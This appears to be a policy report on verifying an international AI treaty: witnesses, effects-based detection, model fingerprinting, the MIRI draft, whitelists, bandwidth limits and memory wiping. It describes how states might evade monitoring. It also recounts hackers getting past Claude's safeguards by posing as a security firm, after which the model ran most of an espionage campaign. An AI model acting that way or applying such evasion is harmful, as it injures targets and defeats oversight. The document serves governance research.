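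Finding a building also reveals little about what goes on in it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said on its website that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much. Operators would have to declare that information.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the four checks to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They think inspectors, cameras, sensors and reruns would be enough for known chips, because the verifier could have a facility shut down if doubt remained. They assessed only technical feasibility, and a government might well refuse to let foreigners shut down its data centers.

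### Witnesses

Three of the six layers rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group of people quiet, rather than on measuring computation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in AI model papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The GPT-4 figure leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing. Data centers add more potential witnesses. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's very large site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers for about two years.

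A state could watch or threaten its employees, so an anonymous telephone line would not be enough. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier controls. All visits would last the same length of time, so the operator could not tell who had reported something. Each employee could read the declarations about their own work on a computer that both sides supervise without seeing the screen. A technician might know nothing of a covert model but still notice that a group of chips listed as idle in March had been running all month.

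The verifier could also offer rewards and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, and individual awards range from 10 to 30 percent of the fines. To discourage invented accusations, the verifier would pay only after independently confirming a report. An operator might try to hold back the employees who know of the covert model, or send impostors in their place, but each impostor would also know that something was wrong.

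Interviews might reveal covert use even when people try to hide it, because everyone in the group would have to tell the same false story. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would help, but do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies could investigate without the operator's consent. In a treaty between the United States and China, smaller countries might rely on each power to watch the other.

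Witnesses also make the technical checks harder to cheat, because cheating requires people to carry it out. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do this, and the contractor's employees could talk.

The chance that a witness exposes a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of n people independently reveals it with probability q, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1 percent, that chance is about 95 percent for a project with 300 people and 18 percent for one with 20. A careful state would also choose the 20 for their loyalty and monitor them, which would lower q.

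A state that already holds a finished model no longer needs the hundreds of researchers who trained it, and Baker and colleagues doubt that verification layers based on staff would reliably expose a small deployment. Automation could further shrink the staff needed as AI systems take over more of the engineering, though somebody would still have to give the orders and maintain the data center. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do the engineering to report violations. A state might remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know of the violation.

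### Readiness and small deployments

Baker and colleagues do not claim that states could rely on the whole scheme today. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably, though the staff-based layers need comparatively little preparation. Precise accounts might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. When they wrote in 2025, most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no research.

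Ansari also concludes that the hardware mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counters of a chip's work, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. Until then, Scher and Thiergart argue, greater physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Verification would then depend more on how many inspectors a state admits.

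The scheme also leaves out small deployments, although Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable model might be dangerous even at small scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatic checks on the content of all inference. These would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which would bring far more sites under the treaty.

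Baker and colleagues think only two of the six layers, security features inside the chips and network taps, might work for small deployments. Both need a great deal of engineering. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips, and flaws in the chips' security might force operators to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

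## The view that a covert model's effects would reveal it

Compute accounting works poorly against small deployments and cannot cover chips that the verifier does not know about. A third view is that a covert model's effects would reveal it. A state that breaks a treaty on advanced AI takes a large risk, so it must want something from the forbidden model that permitted models cannot provide. Once it uses that advantage, other states may notice break-ins at networks that had resisted attack for years, or a series of discoveries with no plausible authors. The verifier could look for these effects without knowing where the chips are or getting the operator's consent.

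The argument has four steps:

1. A state would take the risk only for an ability that permitted models lack.
2. The ability is worth something only if the state uses it.
3. Using it changes something that outsiders can see.
4. Outsiders can work out that permitted models, and people working with them, did not cause the change.

The strongest part of this view is the claim that an unused ability is worthless. Suppose a spy agency has a model that can break into almost any bank, but dares to use it only where an ordinary team might have succeeded. The agency saves some labor and gains little else. Fear of exposure therefore limits how useful a covert model is, even if nobody ever detects it.

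The claim about motive is weaker. A treaty might forbid a model because its owner skipped the required safety tests or removed its safeguards. A state could want such a model because it refuses no requests, and the model's work would then show no unusual skill.

### How large the gap has to be

The clue is the gap between what happened and what permitted models could have done. Bayes' rule, written with odds, shows how much depends on the size of that gap:

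odds after = odds before × P(feat | covert model) / P(feat | permitted models only)

In a hypothetical case, analysts put the chance that a state runs a covert model at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. The state's hackers then break into several foreign power companies within a week. The analysts estimate that the chance of this in a given year is 50 percent for a state with a covert model and 1 percent for one with only permitted models. The break-ins are therefore 50 times as likely with a covert model, which raises the odds to 50 to 19, or a probability of about 72 percent.

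If better permitted models increased the 1 percent to 10 percent, the same feat would raise the analysts' estimate to only 21 percent. If the state used its covert model for work that permitted models do equally well, such as routine propaganda, the ratio would be 1 and the analysts would learn nothing.

The analysts would struggle most to estimate the 1 percent. They would have to know what the best permitted models can do when skilled people run them with a great deal of computation, which can make a lawful model perform like a stronger one. They could set permitted models the same task and give them a large budget. Success would remove most of the suspicion, but failure would prove less, because the state's hackers might be better than the analysts at directing a model.

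Whether a covert model's effects would reveal it also depends on the treaty's terms. If the treaty froze permitted models at their current ability, a more capable covert model would keep its lead and its achievements would continue to stand out. If it let permitted models improve, they might catch up with a stolen model within a year or two. Supporters of the effects view can fairly reply that the state using the stolen model would by then have lost its advantage too. But it would have had the advantage in the meantime, and evidence of early use would be harder to interpret once others could do the same things.

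### An espionage campaign on a commercial model

A real espionage campaign shows that a model's developer can be in a good position to notice misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to spy on about 30 targets, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The hackers got past Claude's safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defenses. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

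Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the discovery to the company's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of its models. The attackers sent their requests to Anthropic's own service, so the company had records to investigate. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic did.

A covert operator would run its own copy of a model on its own chips, so no outside company would see the requests. Victims might discover the intrusion, but they would have to guess whether a model was involved and, if so, which one.

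A covert operator would be easier to detect if it rented its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and host governments would probably notice violations on their chips or territory sooner than an international verifier would. If they had a duty to report violations, their silence could count as a sign of complicity. This would help little against a state that used its own data centers, because the host government would be the violator.

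The campaign also shows that a commercial model could already do most of the work of breaking into large organizations in 2025. Similar break-ins today would therefore be weak evidence of a forbidden model, and they are probably not rare. Malpedia, a catalog of malicious software, lists Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 labels of the same kind as GTG-1002.

### Whether text can identify a model

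Without a provider's records, investigators would have only what the covert model left behind, such as emails, code and social media posts. Researchers have developed many ways to identify a model, but most need more than text found in the open.

*AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a signature that distinguishes a specific model from others. A fingerprint comes from the model's own parameters or behavior, whereas a watermark is a signal that somebody adds on purpose. White-box methods read a fingerprint from the weights or from the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Black-box methods rely only on sending the model questions and studying its replies, usually through an API, the interface that software uses to call a model.

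One black-box method relies on models picking some numbers more often than others when asked for a random one. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the tester repeatedly asks a model for a random number, a favorite number or a random letter, in four languages. The tester uses fixed instructions, requires one-word answers, turns off the model's reasoning mode, and sets how random the replies are. The frequencies of the answers form the model's fingerprint. *Forty Questions* (2026) also identifies models from one-word answers.

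Another method, model equality testing, sends the same requests to a service and to a reference copy of a model, then compares the two sets of replies. According to *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), other methods need the reference model's parameters, or need its owner to have trained it to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt.

Unrelated models can also match by chance. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test that gives the suspect model a set of special prompts and records which of two chosen words it favors as its first word after each. The tester then compares the results with those from a known model. Two unrelated models may agree on many prompts because their developers used similar training text or designs, so the method first estimates how much agreement to expect between unrelated models. If that were 70 percent, a 75 percent match would be weak evidence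 that the two models are related. A tester who can see the probability the model gives each word can read its preference directly, but one who cannot has to repeat each prompt many times.

Methods for identifying a model vary in reliability, even with access to an API. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes black-box methods as less reliable than white-box ones, because a model's outputs vary more than its parameters do. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether two services run models of the same family if they count the same number of tokens in a prompt. The test was perfect on the data used to develop it. On new data, it could assess only half of the cases, and it recognized half of the related pairs among those. If the cases it could assess were typical, it would find about a quarter of all related pairs.

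The table shows what access each method needs.

| Method | What the tester needs | Use against a model that outsiders cannot question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on the writing of different models | The text, and samples from each candidate model | Can compare the text only with known models |
| One-word answers | Many replies under fixed settings, and a stored fingerprint | None |
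| Model equality testing | Replies from the suspect service and from a reference model | None |
| Secret prompt trained into the weights | A reply from the suspect copy | None |
| Watermark | An operator that leaves the watermark in | None if the operator removes it |
| White-box fingerprint | The weights or internal computations | None until inspectors find the model and gain access |

Some companies offer unreleased models to the public under invented names. Outsiders can try several of these methods on such a model because anyone may question it. A covert model's operator has no reason to allow that, but if the model holds conversations, for instance through fake social media accounts, investigators could question it to a limited extent. They could not control its settings or see its instructions, and another person or model might edit its replies. If the operator had stolen the model,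 the original developer could try a secret prompt in one of these conversations.

Only the classifiers work on text that investigators happen to find. A classifier learns from samples of each model's writing, and investigators would have no samples from a covert model. The classifier might therefore attribute the text to the most similar known model, or match it to none. Text from a lawful model that its owner had recently modified could give the same result.

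Detectors of AI-written text are built for the easier task of determining whether a machine wrote a passage. Even a perfect detector would not help much in identifying covert AI use, because permitted models produce machine-written text too.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

Scientific results should be a better test of the effects view, because they are public and experts can judge how hard they were to obtain. In 2026 OpenAI had a model ahead of the ones it sold, which outsiders could not use. No treaty forbade the model, and OpenAI announced its results itself, so the case is useful for asking what outsiders could have inferred before the announcement.

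According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training the model on August 28 and considered it "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time. On September 1 OpenAI heard rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions with a $1 million prize each. It then set the new model to work on all the open problems.

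One of them asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. A group of about 10,000 agents proved that they can, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI announced the result on September 8.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that rumors reaching OpenAI credited Anthropic with solving two Millennium problems. The rumors probably referred to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was working with him in his spare time. The two had solved three problems closely related to Navier–Stokes. So the rumors were wrong about who had done the work and what they had solved, and a verifier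 who followed them would have investigated the wrong company.

News of the work did spread quickly, though. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dates the pair's breakthrough to August 15, about two weeks before OpenAI heard the rumors. This is better evidence for relying on witnesses than on effects, since people talked about the work before anyone had published it.

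OpenAI told Buckmaster and Alpöge about its own result on September 6. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumors about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians before the public announcement. No outsider in these accounts deduced from a mathematical result that OpenAI had a new model.

The finished proof might not have revealed the model either. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for almost a year and used commercial models extensively, mainly Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's agents took less than four days, but readers of a proof cannot see how long it took to write. A full solution to Navier–Stokes would have astonished mathematicians, but many might have believed that two gifted people had found it with a commercial model.

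The computation would also have been easy to overlook. OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. Willison estimates that this would cost $15 million at Astra's public rates, though he notes that the new model's real cost is unknown. Google's interfaces reportedly handle 32 billion tokens a minute, so they process that many in under ten minutes.

Later in September, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. It did not say which ones, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On October 6 the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, but it still did not name the model or publish the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI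 shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory panel had urged AI companies to disclose both, along with the computation they used.

These results needed far less effort than the Navier–Stokes proof. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every published result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a subscription service from OpenAI. If every attempt took that much, the whole project would have used about as much computation as 500 subscribers running the service for 24 hours.

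A covert operator could choose how to release such results. If 372 families of results from one organization appeared on the same day, observers would suspect a new model. If the operator gave a few results a month to mathematicians in different fields, who published them under their own names, the pattern would be much harder to see. But the operator would need the mathematicians to stay silent, and each one would be another possible witness.

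Analysts would also have to check that the results were correct and new. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Lean versions existed for about 42 percent of the main results. Lean can confirm a proof's logic but cannot show who or what wrote it, or whether the result was already known. Experts often need months or years to review a major result, so an apparent run of major results might remain unconfirmed for that long.

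Models on sale were solving open problems too. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that, days before the October release, Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra found the results using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Customers could buy access to Astra by September. Solving an open problem was therefore now weak evidence of a secret model, and only solutions to the hardest problems still suggested one.

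A visible success can also encourage others to match it. Willison asks whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead rivals to spend millions of dollars to find it first. If so, lawful developers might soon repeat whatever a covert model had done, and a later investigator would find several organizations able to do it.

### Effects that appear too late

Baker and colleagues include public information among the tools that could support verification, since a forbidden deployment might have visible economic, scientific or military effects. They treat it only as a supplement to their six layers of verification. Their main objection is that the effects might not be evident until the model has caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. If a treaty exists to prevent a devastating cyberattack, for example, detecting the model through the attack would be too late.

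Late evidence can still deter a state that expects punishment afterwards. This works best when the harm is obvious and the responsible state is easy to identify. But Baker and colleagues doubt that outsiders could quickly tell whether an advance came from ordinary work, lawful AI or a forbidden model. A government that suddenly had better missiles could credit its engineers, who might have done part of the work.

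Using a covert model only for internal research would further delay its visible effects. An operator could use the model to improve the training methods for its permitted models, without letting it write anything for the public. Outsiders would see only that the operator's permitted models were improving faster than its rivals'. Better staff, better data or more chips could also explain that.

A verifier could still use unusual effects to decide where to look. If one company's products improved far faster than its declared research seemed to allow, inspectors could ask for its records or interview its engineers. The effects would justify the inquiry, but inspectors would need evidence from inside the company, such as recomputation of its declared work, to determine the cause. The operator could avoid that attention by sharing the covert model's improvements slowly, but would lose part of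 its lead.

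## The view that permitted use must be restricted first

Accounts of computing leave gaps when lawful work takes many forms, and a covert model's effects may not be visible until it has done harm. A fourth view holds that the treaty should therefore restrict permitted use. If operators have fewer lawful ways to run their chips, there are fewer lawful activities that a covert model's computing could be mistaken for. Tax authorities apply the same idea when they require restaurants to put every sale through a sealed till. Restaurants can still sell meals, but making a sale without using the till becomes an offense in itself.

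### The MIRI draft and its gap

The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to them. The United States and China would govern the agreement at first, and a technical body would check compliance.

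Much of the draft concerns where AI chips are and what they are used for. Within 120 days, every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would register these chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inside the facilities, the technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power and heat, and reruns of declared work.

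These checks are mainly meant to distinguish training from inference, so they would not catch covert inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether somebody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

They accepted this gap because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being used. They write that if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, a treaty would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. Their judgment about models' abilities is more than a year old. The mathematics that OpenAI's unreleased model produced in 2026 is a reason to revisit it, though proving theorems is not the same as building better AI.

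### Six restrictions

The table lists six restrictions that could narrow the gap and how each would affect the three ways to hide covert use. Some of the restrictions come from the MIRI draft and others from separate proposals.

| Restriction | Undeclared work on declared chips | Misdeclared work on declared chips | Work on undeclared chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitelist that covers internal use | No effect | Exposes a false model name, if the verifier can rerun samples | No effect |
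| Forbidden uses | Helps if somebody notices the effects | Helps if somebody notices the effects or can check requests | Helps if somebody notices the effects |
| Separate sites for AI chips | Little effect | Ends false claims of non-AI work | Makes AI chips found elsewhere suspect |
| Weights kept at a few guarded sites | Little effect | Little effect | Keeps permitted models off hidden chips |
| Bandwidth limits | Slow the loading of a covert model | Slow the loading of a covert model | No effect |
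| Memory wiping | Deletes a covert model, which the operator must reload | Deletes a covert model, which the operator must reload | No effect |

The last column is the weakest. Only a search for chips, or a register of them, deals directly with hidden clusters.

### Approved models and forbidden uses

The MIRI draft includes a whitelist of training methods. A whitelist of models could instead identify each permitted model by a hash, a short string calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. The verifier would only have to check whether the hash of the model in use is on the list, without judging how capable the model is. An operator caught running an unlisted model would be in breach even if the model were harmless.

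The list would have to include models that a company or ministry uses only internally. Otherwise an operator could claim that any unfamiliar model is an unreleased test version, which AI companies do have. The EU's AI Act already covers internal use with narrow exceptions, but *Beyond Training* describes methods for applying those duties to inference as undeveloped.

Chips could enforce the list. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers a chip with one model's weights fused into the metal, which could run very little else. The idea is unlikely to suit industry, because developers often release new models and each would need its own manufacturing process.

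A more practical option uses Confidential Computing, in which the chip can sign a record of the software it started. An outsider could compare that record with the whitelist. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use the technique to show customers that nobody can read their data. But the largest models do not fit inside one protected chip, and Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware they are asked to trust.

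A treaty could also ban all models from certain uses, such as breaking into foreign networks or automating research on stronger AI. This would help investigators who can see only a covert model's effects. In the earlier example of hacked power companies, analysts had to estimate whether permitted models could have carried out the attacks. If the treaty banned all models from such break-ins, analysts would only have to show that an AI system carried them out and which state was responsible.

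Finding forbidden use inside a data center is harder. Many AI companies already scan requests for signs that a customer is trying to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough the scans are. *Beyond Training* rates 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state could, for example, switch off the scan for its own requests.

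### Separate sites and guarded weights

If a building did only AI work, its operator couldn't pass off a covert model as scientific simulation, which occupied 5,000 chips in the earlier ledger. Scher and colleagues propose that countries avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except computers that support the chips. They cite START I, the 1991 US-Soviet arms treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that each side could monitor them more easily.

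The technical body could also restrict the numerical precision of chips. AI models tolerate heavily rounded numbers, but many simulations need high precision. Chips at a simulation site would run AI slowly if they could only compute at high precision. However, Scher and colleagues do not consider separate sites strictly necessary. Many data centers now mix AI chips with other hardware, and separating them might be harder than monitoring them together.

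The case for separating commercial AI from military sites is stronger. If a building serves both a tax authority and an intelligence agency, the state can lawfully cite the agency's secrets to keep inspectors out of the whole building. If the tax authority's work moved elsewhere, inspectors could check it fully. The military site would still need its own arrangement, and the MIRI draft allows lighter physical access there.

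A treaty could also apply Scher and Thiergart's idea of locking weights inside a closely watched data center to every permitted model. Suppose it named 30 sites. A state could not then claim that a large cluster anywhere else was serving a permitted model, or secretly copy a permitted model onto hidden chips to gain extra computation.

But the rule would not cover weights that a state had already hidden or that developers had published. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and do not think anyone could stop people from using the many that are free to download. The operator of a cluster outside the 30 sites could therefore always claim to be running one of those models, unless the whitelist excluded them.

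*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a similar concentration of chips. Under Plan A, a proposal from a forecasting group, the United States and China would track 98.5 percent of chips, using audited data centers called "whitesites". The untracked 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

### Bandwidth limits and memory wiping

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) studies limits on the connections between chips as a check on training. A covert model would pass this check. But limiting a group of chips' connection to the outside would also slow the delivery of a covert model to them, which matters if the verifier also wipes their memory regularly.

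Suppose a group of 128 H100s has a connection limited to 10 megabits per second. At four bytes per token, that is room for about 300,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for text. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would need about nine days to arrive:

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

If the verifier wiped the chips every week, a covert model loaded under the limit would never finish loading. The permitted model could be reloaded in about five minutes from a guarded copy inside the building, over a separate line of 25 gigabits per second. The wipe would also erase a covert model that an operator had loaded before the limit took effect, or had kept in memory for use during idle hours, when hidden work fits most easily.

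Smaller files weaken the scheme. A model of 200 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes and would arrive in 22 hours, so the verifier would have to wipe the chips at least daily. An operator might also send only a small change to the permitted model, such as one that removes its safeguards. A one-gigabyte change would arrive in 13 minutes. Customers who send video need much more bandwidth than those who send text, so a limit high enough for video would also speed up the delivery of a covert model.

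The verifier also needs proof that the wipe took place. In a simple version, it fills the chips' memory with random data and asks for an answer that depends on all of it. A chip that had kept a secret model would not have room for all the data. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested protocols for proving erasure that were designed for cheap internet-connected devices. The protocols were workable, though slow devices could take several seconds, and network speed mattered more than earlier studies had suggested.

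AI chips have far more memory than such devices. The 128 H100s in the example hold about 10 terabytes, and filling them with random data through the limited connection would take about 95 days. The verifier would need its own equipment in the building or a protocol that sends much less data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three measures that researchers should make reliable first: frequent memory wipes, proof that chips are doing particular work, and accurate recomputation of outputs.

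Wiping is a backup if the verifier can already check everything that leaves the chips, because a covert model is of little use if its answers cannot get out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes doing this check with a gateway on every cable out of a site. The gateway would also remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in the parts of a message that computers use for routing. Reducing the number of sites and the cables out of each would reduce the number of gateways needed.

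### Cost and delay

Lawful users would bear much of the burden. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would give up some benefits of AI and burden industry and financial markets, but they argue that owners could keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners of small clusters could move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a government did take property, it could pay compensation.

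The restrictions might also be temporary. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that its measures would take around a year to put in place, so a year into an agreement, governments would have had two years to develop security features on the chips, which might be more robust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about doing without such restrictions. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could probably verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centers within a few years, given serious effort and new verification hardware. If so, the case for restricting permitted use first is strongest for a treaty that must start soon.

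A whitelist would also delay companies, because they would have to wait for approval of each new model. To shorten the wait for training runs, the MIRI draft would have the technical body approve a set of small changes before a run began, and would let it presume approval for uses such as medical technology. A model whitelist could use both methods. The draft's fastest procedure lets the technical body's director change some limits immediately for 30 days, but only where waiting would create a security risk, so it would not help a company that simply wanted approval sooner.

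Slow approval would also make the whitelist less useful as evidence. If honest companies got tired of waiting and ran unlisted versions of their models, inspectors would often find unlisted models, and an unlisted model would no longer be suspicious.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics of Plan A often call it a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post rejects the charge, and it has a point about chip registers, since a government can know where a chip is without reading anybody's messages. Separate sites and bandwidth limits are no more intrusive. Enforcing rules on forbidden uses, however, requires some person or program to examine what users ask. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

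Gloria Z replies that a treaty could require every request to pass through an approved safety filter inside a protected chip, so that no official ever sees the request. The operator would prove that the filter ran without handing over conversations. This would answer most of the privacy objection if the hardware were trustworthy, but establishing that raises the auditing problem again. Until the hardware can be trusted, a treaty could drop its ban on particular uses and keep the other five restrictions.

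The power that the restrictions give to a few governments is harder to defend. The MIRI draft starts with a council of two countries, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that having no treaty would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Readers who think superintelligence is near will find this persuasive, but countries outside the council would still have two rivals deciding which AI they may run.

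The council's rules also make verification harder, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every council member. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and by relying on their intelligence agencies to investigate independently. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would not show what was at the site.

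### Staying out

A strict treaty gives states a reason not to join, since those outside could run any model they liked. The main reply in the MIRI draft is that members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, so access to chips under supervision would be a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could stop that too if necessary.

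This works best against countries that depend on imports. Scher and colleagues note that China has its own growing chip industry, and regard both China and the United States as essential members. The draft requires a state that leaves to give 12 months' notice and to remove or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment. It also allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state that is building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that penalties may still fail, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program despite UN sanctions.

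## How many chips a useful covert deployment needs

The four views differ partly because their supporters assume covert deployments of different sizes. If a useful deployment needed 200,000 chips, rough accounts would expose it and few sites could hold it. If it needed only 200, the accounts of an operator with a million chips would have to be accurate to about 0.02% to expose it.

### The formula

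Multiplying and dividing three numbers gives a first estimate:

chips = copies × tokens per second per copy ÷ tokens per second per chip

A copy here means one agent working on a task or one conversation with a person. A group of chips stores one set of the model's weights and uses it to run hundreds or thousands of copies at the same time.

Suppose a state wants to run 10,000 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second, or roughly 2,250 English words a minute. Together they write 500,000 tokens a second, which takes 100 chips if each chip produces 5,000 tokens a second, or 500 chips if each produces 1,000. For an operator with a million chips, that is 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the fleet.

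Those two speeds are round numbers, but public benchmarks provide measured ones. In MLPerf, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, companies run the same models under the same rules. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results from version 6.1, including the interactive test for DeepSeek-R1. That test allows at most 15 milliseconds between tokens, so each copy writes about 67 tokens a second. Under that limit, a rack of 72 GB300 chips, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, produced 260,098 tokens a second, or about 3,600 per chip. The 10,000 copies would therefore need about 140 chips, or two racks.

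The table repeats the calculation for other models and chips.

| Model and chip | MLPerf test | Tokens per second per chip | Chips for 500,000 tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120B on GB300 | Interactive | 9,300 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 | Interactive | 3,600 | 140 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB200 | Interactive | 3,300 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on H200 (2025 software) | Server | 556 | 900 |
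| Llama 3.1 405B on GB300 | Server | 259 | 1,930 |

The server tests allow slower answers than the interactive ones, so the figures in the last two rows are probably too low for copies that write 50 tokens a second. The H200 figure comes from NVIDIA, and MLCommons did not verify it. The H200 matches the older H100 in arithmetic speed but has more memory.

A model's speed depends on how many weights it uses for each token as well as on its total size. DeepSeek-R1 has more weights than Llama 3.1 405B, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion. Another mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-120B, uses 5.1 billion per token, according to the cloud company Lambda. The technology news site Wccftech lists 8,064 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek-R1 and 259 for Llama, on the same chips and in the same round of tests.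 A state that chose an efficient design for its covert model could therefore run it on about a thirtieth of the chips that a badly chosen design would need.

The formula breaks down for very small deployments, because the chips must have enough memory for the whole model. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a forum post, gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model spread over 20 H100s. To write one token for one copy, the chips spend 27 milliseconds reading the weights from memory and about 0.05 milliseconds on arithmetic. They produce 37 tokens a second and leave 99.8 percent of their arithmetic capacity unused. The chips can reuse each reading of the weights for many copies, so the next few hundred copies add very little time, and an operator needs the same 20 chips for ten copies as for one.

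### How far to trust the benchmark

Companies tune their systems for benchmarks like MLPerf. *About InferenceX*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, warns that participants often submit benchmark-specific software whose results don't match real-world performance. The firm runs a separate test of long, multi-step coding sessions because agents reread a growing history of files and earlier results. A covert operator running agents should expect fewer tokens per chip than MLPerf suggests, and would also need spare chips for busy periods.

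Two other factors reduce the number of chips needed. The first is better software. NVIDIA reports that, within six months, software improvements let the same GB300 systems produce up to 2.7 times as many tokens on the DeepSeek-R1 server test. With the full gain, a deployment that needed 1,000 chips would need about 370 six months later, so a treaty threshold written as a number of chips would go out of date quickly. The second is that the operator can accept slower copies. In the server test, which allows each copy to write as few as 12.5 tokens a second, a GB300 produced about 7,000 tokens a second. Ten thousand copies at that pace would need only 18 chips, although each would take four times as long to finish its work.

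The largest uncertainty is how much computing power the covert model would need. It would presumably be more capable than DeepSeek-R1 and might need far more, but leading companies do not publish how fast their best models run on a given chip.

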